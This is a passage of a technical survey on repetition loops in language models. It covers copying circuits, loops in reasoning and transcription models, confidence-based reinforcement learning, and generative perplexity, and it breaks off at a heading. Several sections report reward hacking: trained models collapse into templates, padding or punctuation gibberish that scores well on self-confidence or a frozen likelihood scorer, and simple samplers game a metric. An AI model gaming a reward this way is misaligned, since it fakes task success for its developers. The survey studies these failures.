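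The same team checked whether larger models avoid the problem. In OPT, a family of open models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters, but further growth helped less, and the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a lot. Further training had a larger effect on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Training on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, reduced the share of repeated two-token sequences in its output from 47.79% to 15.08%. Training instead on instruction data made from Wikipedia, which contained about twice as much repetition as Alpaca, raised the share to 54.10%. The two collections also differ in other ways, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole difference in results.

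### Copying circuits

Other research looks for the parts of the network that do the copying. Most current language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. Each head selects earlier tokens and passes information from them to the current position. Suppose the context is A B C A B, and the model must predict the next token. In an early layer, one head adds to each token some information about the token before it, so C is marked as following B. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses that information to find C and raises the probability that C comes next.

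*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls the later head an induction head and argues that such heads help models pick up many kinds of pattern from their context, not only exact copies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes experiments on a small model that support this view, but warns that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. In a loop, each new copy gives the induction head another match. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a theory that induction heads can come to dominate the output so strongly that the other heads have little effect.

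Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that this can be only part of the explanation. They cut 16,000 human sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia, a family of open research models, continue each one with greedy decoding. The output became repetitive in 82% of cases. For each of these loops, they made a second prompt that showed the repeating phrase twice. Both prompts led to the same output, but the model gave the repeating phrase high probability from the start after the natural opening, whereas after the two copies the probability started lower and rose quickly.

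The two cases also differed in which attention heads contributed. Two heads favoured the loop in both, but after a natural opening they reached full strength only once the phrase had already repeated. Many other heads also contributed a little to the natural loops. Something else therefore often seems to start the loop, and the copying circuit contributes later. The method shows which tokens each head favours, but not whether removing that head would stop the loop.

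Other evidence suggests that models differ in how they produce repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared induction heads with individual neurons linked to repetition. The two tended to occur in the same layers in Gemma-2B but did not align strongly in the Pythia and LLaMA models tested.

The data and circuit explanations are compatible, because training data can teach a network to build a copying circuit. It is still uncertain how far the data alone determine whether a model will loop. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models. He started from two random tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token, giving the model only the last two tokens each time. He then counted how many of 96 starts ended with one token repeating forever. The share was 43% for a Pythia model with 160 million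 parameters but 5% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, although both were trained on the same collection of text.

The result suggests that training text and model size don't fully explain repetition. But the effect vanished in four of the six models he tested with 16 tokens of context, and real decoding uses a much longer context. He also stresses that comparing finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training, such as the one by Li and colleagues.

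### Confident models with varied output

Hyperfitting is evidence that confidence alone does not cause loops, though the two often occur together. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on 2,000 short passages of fiction, 20 times over, until they predicted those passages almost perfectly. The models then made very confident predictions about other text as well. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the average entropy of its next-token predictions on human text fell from 3.47 to 1.46. Despite this lower entropy, the model did not loop more than before.

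The model's greedy output became much more varied. In the last 96 tokens of each passage, the share of distinct tokens rose from 34.5% to 62.6%, compared with 73.8% in human text. Human judges also liked the results better, rating the model's continuation at least as good as the original human one 42.9% of the time, up from 25.6%. The ordinary model with nucleus sampling achieved this 38.5% of the time.

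The model could have achieved this by copying its training passages, so the researchers checked. Fewer than 2% of the texts from hyperfitted models shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training set. When a program prevented the model from copying longer passages, judges still rated its continuations at least as good as the human ones 41.2% of the time. Text stuck in a short loop couldn't have had so many distinct tokens, though the study didn't count loops directly.

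A model can therefore be confident without looping, as long as its confident choices lead to new text. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesise that hyperfitting teaches a model to rank a good token first, which would address one of the flaws that Welleck and colleagues saw in the likelihood objective. It remains unclear why training on so little text has this effect. Judging by perplexity would have wrongly suggested that hyperfitting made the model worse, because perplexity on the human passages rose from 13.1 to 103. Perplexity on fixed text penalises overconfidence, as in the example of the two-word language.

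### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as developers trained models on better instructions and answers, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. These are the rates under greedy decoding:

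| Model | Parameters | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 4% |

Under a looser definition that counted ten tokens appearing ten times as a loop, the rate for QwQ would have been 49%. But nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula the solution needed repeatedly.

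The two OpenThinker3 models learned from solutions that QwQ had written. If they had learned its distribution perfectly, they would loop as rarely as QwQ does, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. They propose a simple way in which such errors could produce loops. Suppose that at some point in a solution, QwQ goes back over earlier work with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the correct next step. A smaller model may be unable to tell the correct step from $n-1$ others, so it divides the remaining probability equally among all $n$. Greedy decoding then goes back whenever

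$$p>\frac{1-p}{n}$$

If the smaller model gives going back a probability of $p=0.3$ and splits the remaining 0.7 evenly among $n=5$ possible next steps, each step gets only 0.14, so the model goes back. QwQ would move on, because it gives the correct step 0.7. If nothing changes, the smaller model goes back again the next time it reaches this point.

This account fits one example, in which the smaller OpenThinker3 model got stuck repeating that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its solution off just before the final loop and had each model continue from there five times. The small model looped every time, while QwQ never did. Most of the models also looped more on harder problems, which makes sense if the correct next step is harder to learn in those problems.

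Pipis and colleagues also tested where self-reinforcement comes from, using a small transformer that had to find its way through a simple network of points. Ordinarily, its probability of returning to the start stayed about the same however many times it had already returned. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, that probability rose towards 1 as the model kept returning. This supports the data explanation by showing that very little looping text can produce self-reinforcement. However, the task is far simpler than real mathematics, and the result gives little indication of how much of the looping in larger models comes from looping text in their training data.

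Developers usually avoid these loops by raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random. At higher temperatures most loops disappeared, but the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer solutions than QwQ, presumably because they still gave the useful steps too little probability. Sampling doesn't remove every kind of loop. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed solutions to problems from the same contest and looked for models that kept returning to a line of reasoning they had already rejected. A substantial fraction did so under both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, though larger models did it less.

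### Loops in document transcription

Loops also occur when models transcribe scanned pages, even though the task has essentially one correct output and the most probable text should therefore be a good choice. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on a transcription model, describes repeated fragments as a common failure in long outputs and links them to uncertain or unfamiliar input. Similarly, in mathematics, loops are more common on hard problems.

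*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fall into repetition loops on 496 documents in Brazilian Portuguese. It counted an output as degenerate if it contained repeated passages and ran until it reached the length limit. The rate was 1.4% for olmOCR-2, 5.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 11.7% for GLM-OCR, 22.0% for DeepSeek-OCR and 34.0% for gemma-3-4b. The researchers work for a company that developed a competing model, and they chose a language in which some of these models may have had little training, so the rates may be lower on other documents. Even a few loops can waste a lot of computing time, because each one runs until it reaches the length limit. In some cases, a single loop nearly doubled the computing time for a whole batch of requests.

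Further training can make loops less common. *LightOnOCR* (2026) measured how often LightOnOCR-2's transcriptions contained text with a compression ratio above about 7.7, which indicates heavy repetition. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition reduced the share of such outputs from 1.14% to 0.50%. However, other rewards can train a model to loop.

Loop rates for the leading commercial models are scarcer, and Cardoso and colleagues give none. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) includes two commercial models. Each model saw 2,465 images of handwriting and corrected another program's rough transcriptions. A phrase of two to four words that occurred three or more times counted as a loop. In one set of transcriptions, loops appeared in 3.37% of outputs from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.42% from Qwen3-VL-8B, but in none from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.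 Claude Sonnet 5 produced no loops either, though both commercial models occasionally returned an empty output. The newer Qwen model looped less than the older one here but more on the Portuguese documents (5.65% against 2.42%), so loop rates on one task don't reliably predict those on another. The Urdu paper doesn't attribute the difference between commercial and Qwen models to the commercial models being stronger, because the models also differed in family, numerical precision and the software that ran them.

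## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

When developers use reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, they normally reward an answer if it matches an answer key or passes tests. When neither is available, some researchers reward the model for being confident, so training optimises a likelihood measure on the model's own text. Accuracy often rises quickly at first, but with enough training many models end up producing very short answers, loops or templates.

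### Why researchers reward confidence

Answer keys take a lot of work to write, and nobody may be able to write one for problems that even experts can't reliably solve. In programming, tests serve as the answer key, but Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that comprehensive tests rarely exist for the kind of work coding agents do, and that running tests requires an isolated computing environment. Confidence is much easier to measure, because a model already computes the probabilities as it writes.

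The approach assumes that a model is more often right when it is sure. This is plausible when a problem has many possible wrong answers. If 40% of a model's attempts give the correct answer, 42, and the other 60% are split among dozens of wrong answers, moving probability towards the most common answer makes the model more accurate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to older work on training classifiers to make low-entropy predictions on unlabelled data.

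### Four formulas for confidence

Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ the token it actually wrote, $T$ the number of tokens in the answer and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Self-certainty is the average distance of $p_t$ from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\log V-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\log p_t(v)$$

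The token-level entropy reward is the average entropy of the same distributions with the sign reversed, so that confident predictions score higher:

$$r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

The other two rewards use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. One is the mean log-probability, which these papers call trajectory-level entropy, and the other is the probability of the whole sequence:

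$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)\qquad\qquad r_{\text{probability}}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t)$$

Raising the mean log-probability is the same as lowering the perplexity of the model's own answers under the model itself.

Self-certainty and entropy can reward quite different things. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens gives 99% of its probability either to one token or evenly to two, and spreads the last 1% over the rest. The entropy is 0.13 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, so the entropy reward strongly favours settling on one token. Self-certainty barely changes, from 4.59 to 4.58, because it averages over the whole vocabulary and so depends almost entirely on how improbable the hundreds of remaining tokens are.

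### How rewarding likelihood sharpens a model

Sharpening means moving probability towards the outputs a model already favours. The effect is easiest to derive when the scorer is fixed. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before training. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

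$$\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Now define a candidate solution, in which $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. If the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, $r(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, then

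$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.5$ the exponent is 3. Suppose a question has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16, so the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 11 and the first output's probability rises to about 0.996.

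Sharpening keeps the outputs in the same order of probability and widens the gaps between them. Accuracy rises from 50% to 78% if the most likely output is correct, but falls from 30% to 17% if only the second most likely is correct.

Accuracy can fall even when most of the model's answers were right at first. Suppose three different correct solutions have probability 0.2 each and one wrong solution has 0.4. Cubing the probabilities lowers the share of correct answers from 60% to 27%, for the same reason that a search for the most probable reply returns "Fine, thanks". Majority voting, a related method, avoids this problem by grouping solutions by their final answer. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and those with the most common final answer earn a reward.

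### When the model being trained is also the scorer

All four confidence rewards use probabilities from the model being trained, so every update also changes the reward. Training therefore lacks the fixed end point it would have with a frozen scorer. An output that becomes more probable earns a higher reward, which makes it more probable again.

To see how far this can go, suppose that training reaches the best possible model for the current scores, the new model then rescores every output, and the cycle repeats. The penalty still refers to the original reference model. If the current model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,a}$, the next one is proportional to

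$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\times\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,a}\right)^{1/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+a/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the exponent more than doubles each time:

| Round | Exponent | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.971 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |

The exponent stops growing only if $\beta$ is greater than 1. With $\beta=2$ it approaches 2, which leaves the first output at 0.66. The threshold of 1 is specific to this example, because training methods used in practice average most of these rewards over tokens and rescale them.

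Self-scoring also removes any requirement about which text the model writes. In the formula for chosen text, the divergence between generator and scorer is zero when they are the same model, so only the generator's entropy is left. A self-scoring model can therefore get a perfect score on any text, provided it always writes that same text, whereas a frozen scorer gives a bad score to text to which it assigns low probability. The text a self-scoring model ends up writing depends on where training starts and which path training takes.

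He et al. proved a similar result for majority voting. If the most common answer stays the same and every update increases its share, the share approaches 100%. They checked this on four problems, training a model on one problem at a time with 1,024 sampled solutions at each step. For one problem, the most common answer's share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% in ten steps and to 99.8% in fifty. It also passed 98% for the other three.

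### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the average of the eight. They compared majority voting with the four confidence rewards, and tested each model on competition problems from the AIME and the AMC, a related contest for American schools.

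At first, training with majority voting did as well as training with the answer key, or slightly better. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solutions agreed with one another more and more, but their shared answer was wrong more often.

The team then tried to prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the number of solutions per problem, and the batch size for each update. Some of these choices greatly changed how soon the model collapsed. With majority voting, 32 solutions per problem led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. More solutions make the vote more reliable, but they also push the model harder towards the winning answer. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or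 roughly four passes through the data.

Another experiment shows why accuracy rises if training only amplifies existing preferences. The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the answer from greedy decoding stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two of the other three answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The researchers also trained the model on six problems that it kept getting wrong, one at a time, and in each case it learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. Accuracy can rise because sharpening spreads to other questions, and on some of those the model already leans towards the right answer.

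### How the formula shapes the failure

The five rewards led to different kinds of failure, which mostly follow from their formulas:

| Reward | What raises it | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | fewer tokens | very short answers |
| Mean log-probability | a larger share of predictable tokens | repetitive padding |
| Token-level entropy | more positions where the next token is nearly certain | repetitive padding |
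| Self-certainty | lower probability for unsuitable tokens | slow decline |
| Majority voting | agreement on the final answer | slow decline |

If the reward is the probability of the whole sequence, a model can raise it by leaving out its reasoning steps, because each added token lowers that probability. Mean log-probability and the entropy reward are averages over tokens, so a model can raise them by adding predictable padding. Repetition is an easy way to do this, since each repeat makes the next more likely.

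He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. It very likely would, but the averaged reward is the one that produced repetitive padding in the same experiment.

Training with self-certainty or majority voting didn't collapse within one pass through the data. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so padding doesn't raise the reward. The researchers say self-certainty avoided collapse because pushing a model away from a uniform distribution is less aggressive than maximising probability directly. The 1,000-token example fits this account, because self-certainty gives almost no extra reward for favouring one of two good tokens over the other. But a slow decline in one experiment doesn't show that a reward is safe for other models.

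### Template collapse

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found a much faster failure with self-certainty. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, with seven answers per problem. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average entropy of the next-token predictions fell from 2.4 to 0.08 within 60 steps, and the average answer shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. The model had begun to answer every question with the same kind of short template.

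Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell more slowly than entropy. Accuracy peaked at 72.9% at step 40, then dropped to 22.4% by step 160 and zero by step 200. By step 60, entropy had already fallen by more than 95%, but someone watching only accuracy could have missed the collapse.

A larger version of the model, with seven billion parameters, failed sooner. It kept most of its accuracy until step 80 but scored zero on two mathematics tests from step 100. The team also sampled eight answers to every GSM8K problem and sixteen to every problem in the other test, and from step 120 none was correct. Sampling can avoid a bad mode in an ordinary model because most of the probability lies elsewhere, but this training left very little probability on anything useful.

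Joarder and colleagues' results are closer to those of He and colleagues when both teams use the same model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Joarder and colleagues also saw a gradual decline, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 76.0% at step 40 to 61.5% at step 200. The starting model therefore seems to matter as much as the formula, although the two teams also used different problems and learning rates, and Joarder and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

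Majority voting can also fail abruptly. Joarder and colleagues used a graded version that gives more common answers a higher reward. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GSM8K accuracy dropped from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. The responses became longer and less predictable, but they converged on the same final answer. This is nearly the reverse of the template collapse, because the wording could vary as long as the final answers agreed.

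### Short programs and maximum-length programs

Jin and colleagues tested confidence rewards on code, where majority voting is difficult because two correct programs can look completely different. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and 6,753 competition problems. Their four rewards were self-certainty, token-level entropy, mean log-probability, and the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

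Accuracy again rose early and then declined. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 16.6% of the model's programs were correct at step 30 with the entropy reward, while training on real test results reached 15.4% at step 100. With the self-certainty reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Between steps 10 and 100, all four rewards cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained on test results still wrote about 5,300. The shorter responses also contained fewer words associated with reasoning and more repetition.

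In longer runs, three of the four rewards led to the opposite extreme. Between steps 150 and 170, responses were close to the 8,192-token limit and their entropy was almost zero. When the model wrote 8 or 12 programs per problem instead of 16, the responses stayed short.

The same formula can produce both results because a model can raise its average confidence either by removing uncertain tokens or by outnumbering them with predictable ones. Reasoning contains many uncertain tokens, such as *however* and *suppose*, after which the text could go in several directions. Without them, a response becomes a short template. Adding thousands of predictable tokens also raises the average. Responses that long with almost no entropy are probably loops, although the study doesn't report their content. The formula limits the possible exploits, but details of the training can decide which one appears.

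Self-certainty training also made confidence a worse guide to correctness. Confidence works as a reward only if it is higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones, but the training raised it for both. Their confidence scores therefore overlapped more than they did after training on test results, and the reward becomes less able to pick out the better programs as training continues.

### The KL penalty as a brake

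The penalty for diverging from the reference model, usually called the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence), generally slowed the collapse in these experiments or changed its form, but didn't prevent it. It is the obvious remedy to try because the reference model doesn't write templates or endless loops.

He et al. tried a penalty with $\beta=0.005$. It delayed the collapse of majority voting by about 40 steps but made training less steady. It barely helped with sequence probability or the two entropy rewards. Self-certainty didn't collapse with the penalty, but it had also survived a full pass without one, so the penalty may not be the reason. The template collapse in Qwen2.5 is stronger evidence that the penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse, because those runs already included one of the same strength.

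In the code experiments, the same penalty had mixed effects and did not restore the model's original reasoning. With self-certainty, final accuracy was 13.0% and the final average response length was 1,460 tokens, compared with 9.3% and 607 tokens without the penalty. This comparison overstates the penalty's benefit, because the run with the penalty ended at step 80 and the other at step 200. With the other three rewards, the penalty prevented the 8,000-token outputs, but responses still shrank to between about 1,000 and 1,200 tokens. Final accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower with the entropy reward and slightly higher with the other two.

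The derivation helps explain why the penalty only weakly restrains the model. A penalty can balance a fixed reward, but a self-scored reward keeps growing as the model becomes more certain. A stronger penalty could keep the model closer to its starting point, but it would also limit the useful sharpening. In the three-output example, $\beta=2$ stops the first output's probability at 0.66, so accuracy rises by only 16 percentage points if that output is correct.

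Joarder and colleagues tried a narrower penalty, KL-Cov, which applies only to the 2% of tokens whose probability and reward are most strongly aligned, either both high or both low. They targeted these tokens because earlier work had linked them to most of the loss of entropy. Adding KL-Cov to self-certainty raised GSM8K accuracy at step 160 from 22.4% to 46.2%, but accuracy still fell below 1% after step 200.

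The KL-Cov penalty worked much better when the reward also included agreement on the final answer. Without the penalty, training on the combined reward collapsed at about step 240. With it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still scored 64.9% at step 340, down from a peak of 73.0%. A template can score well on self-certainty, and rambling text with a popular answer can score well on agreement, but it is harder to do both at once. The experiment shows that training can avoid collapse for 340 steps, but it doesn't rule out an exploit in the combined reward.

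### Gibberish under a frozen scorer

Freezing the scorer stops the reward from changing, but an informal online report suggests that the model can still learn to write degenerate text. *Poirot Confronts Goodhart* trained a small model to summarise logs of software-engineering agents, and rewarded it according to the likelihood that a separate, frozen model assigned to the summary given the log. At step 10 the summaries looked plausible but included invented error messages. By step 30 the model was repeating the name of a piece of code, by step 90 it was writing strings of digits, and by step 190 only punctuation, which earned one of the best scores in the run. A KL penalty five times as strong kept the text readable for longer but didn't make it more accurate. Only one run used this reward with the original penalty, so the exact sequence may not be typical.

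The same report describes a run with the scoring reversed. The reward was the likelihood of the original log given the summary, so the scored text was fixed and repeating a name no longer helped. Another AI model rated the best summaries 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Quality then rose and fell erratically, and the reward was usually low when quality was low. One run isn't enough to show that this reward is hard to exploit, but the improvement is what we would expect if likelihood rewards are easier to exploit when the model chooses the text being scored.

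### Early gains and small datasets

Confidence rewards can be useful before the collapse. In the experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training with self-certainty as the reward reached a peak of 72.9% on GSM8K, close to the 74.9% reached by training with an answer key. Part of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The untrained model scored only 1.7% when it had to put its final answer in a box, and training can teach that habit without improving the model's mathematics.

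The best result for self-certainty training comes from Qwen3-4B, a newer model with four billion parameters. Jin and colleagues found that the model solved 41.5% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench after self-certainty training and 34.6% after training on test results. The advantage lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a later version of the benchmark, the two methods were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Larger models, or models that judge their own answers better, may benefit for longer, but size alone doesn't explain the result, since a seven-billion-parameter coding model collapsed much like the small one.

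Training on random rewards helps test claims about early gains. In a version of the code experiment that allowed longer responses, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% after training on random rewards and 14.5% after training on the best confidence reward. At least in that case, the model's confidence was no better than random rewards as a training signal.

Rewarding a model for its own confidence is safer on small datasets. He and colleagues trained models with majority voting for 600 steps. The models remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers got the same results when they repeated the runs with different random samples of 32 and 512 problems. They also chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers, but its accuracy on other competition problems improved.

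Their explanation is that a model can become certain about a few problems without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's divergence from the reference model was 0.057, about half the divergence with 512 problems. This makes the method suitable for test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the questions it has to answer. Training on 40 AMC problems improved accuracy on those problems and on the AIME without a collapse.

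This evidence comes from majority voting and may not extend to the four confidence rewards. When Jin and colleagues used those rewards for test-time training on 279 programming problems, responses collapsed around step 70, and accuracy with the self-certainty reward dropped from 16% to 10%. The dataset was larger than the ones that were safe for majority voting, so its size, the reward and the type of task could all have contributed to the collapse.

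A short period of confidence training can also come before training on real tests, so the early stage would need no tests. In the code experiments, a model that switched to test results after 50 steps of self-certainty training reached 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from using test results throughout. A model that switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%, because its programs had become so similar that there were few differences in test results to reward.

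## How incoherent text earns a good generative perplexity

A frozen scorer can give misleading scores even when nobody trains on them. Developers of diffusion language models use one to compare finished systems by generative perplexity, and programs that just string common words together can match or beat those systems on this measure.

### Why diffusion models need a separate scorer

A diffusion language model starts with a passage in which every position is hidden or holds a random token. It can fill in or revise many positions at each step, so in principle it can finish the passage in fewer steps than there are tokens.

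The model can reach the same text by many routes, which complicates evaluation. Suppose a model reveals three hidden words one at a time and ends with "Lakes freeze over". It could have revealed them in six orders, and the probability of the sentence depends on all six. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, the number of possible orders has 2,640 digits. Some diffusion models work with continuous numbers and convert them to tokens at the end. They have a similar problem because many sets of numbers convert to the same text.

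Developers can often calculate an upper limit on a diffusion model's perplexity instead. But Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) warn in *Generative Frontiers* that the gap between this limit and the true value depends on the model's design. If one model has a true perplexity of 20 and a limit of 26, and another has a true perplexity of 23 and a limit of 24, ranking them by limit puts the worse model first. Researchers therefore usually report generative perplexity, with GPT-2 Large as the scorer. GPT-2 Large suits models trained on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data.

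### Entropy plus divergence

Validation perplexity, the ordinary kind on human text set aside before the test, improves only when a model matches that text better. Generative perplexity also improves when the generator writes less varied text. To see why, let $G$ be the generator, $R$ the scorer and $L$ the length of each text. Generative perplexity is then

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_x G(x)\log\frac{1}{R(x)}\right)$$

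Since $\log\frac{1}{R}=\log\frac{1}{G}+\log\frac{G}{R}$, the sum splits in two:

$$\sum_x G(x)\log\frac{1}{R(x)}=\underbrace{\sum_x G(x)\log\frac{1}{G(x)}}_{H(G)}+\underbrace{\sum_x G(x)\log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)}$$

The first part is the generator's entropy and the second is its divergence from the scorer. Suppose only three texts exist, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three generators would then get these totals, where lower is better:

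| Generator | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the scorer exactly (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Moves halfway towards the first text (0.75, 0.15, 0.1) | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Always writes the first text | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The exact copy has no divergence, but it gets the worst total. The same holds for any scorer that doesn't treat all texts as equally probable. A generator's total is the average of $-\log R(x)$ over the texts it writes, so it can't be lower than the value for the scorer's most probable text. A generator that always emits that text therefore gets the best possible total.

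The divergence term does little to discourage this, because it depends only on the texts that the generator writes. Suppose half of all human texts are news reports and half are recipes, both kinds are equally varied, and the scorer imitates the mixture perfectly. A generator that writes perfect news reports and no recipes gets the same generative perplexity as one that writes both perfectly. By contrast, a model that gave every recipe zero probability would have infinite perplexity on a fixed set of texts that included recipes.

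Subtracting the generator's entropy would leave only the divergence, but Franca and Tong point out that nobody can estimate that entropy reliably from a practical number of samples. If a test uses 1,024 samples and all of them differ, a simple estimate from their frequencies gives $\ln 1024$, or 6.93, whether the generator can write thousands of texts or billions. Even a perfect correction would barely penalise the generator that never writes recipes, because its divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for a whole text, which is less than 0.001 per token in a text of 1,024 tokens.

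### Four samplers that need no training

Franca and Tong tested how easily a program could exploit the measure. They built four samplers from counts of tokens and phrases in the training text, without training a model or consulting the scorer:

- Top-64 draws each token independently from the 64 most frequent ones, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror draws 512 tokens in the same way from the 5,000 most frequent, then copies them to fill the second half of the passage.
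- Periodic-400 lists the 400 most frequent tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the passage is full. It writes the same passage every time.
- Phrase bank joins five-token phrases that it picks at random from the 5,000 most frequent.

None of the samplers produces readable prose. For example, the Periodic-400 passage includes "to of and a in" after some punctuation and the word *the*. The comparison used 1,024 samples of up to 1,024 tokens each from every sampler, as well as from 12 trained systems and OpenWebText. The table shows a selection of the results, with unigram entropy calculated using natural logarithms. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts, and its scores range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

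| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M, a diffusion model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
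| MDLM, a diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

A repeated word list scored much better than the autoregressive baseline, an ordinary model that generates text from left to right, and slightly better than Plaid, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Of the 12 trained systems, only CoBit-M scored better than the list.

An entropy check can detect some of the samplers. Pynadath and colleagues found that most OpenWebText passages have a unigram entropy between 5.2 and 5.7. Top-64 and Phrase bank fall well below that range, which would make a careful reader of the table suspicious. Periodic-400 is above it, which could also look odd, but a shorter list brings the entropy down to roughly the normal range. When Franca and Tong varied the length of the list, versions with a unigram entropy between 5.18 and 5.64 had a generative perplexity of only 4.73 to 7.14, far better than human text.

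The result was similar on LM1B, a collection of news sentences, where a repeated list of 64 tokens scored 29.4. Human text scored 56.9 and the best trained system 72.1. LM1B shuffles its sentences, which raises the perplexity of human text because each sentence gives little help in predicting the next.

### Why a scorer can predict a repeated list

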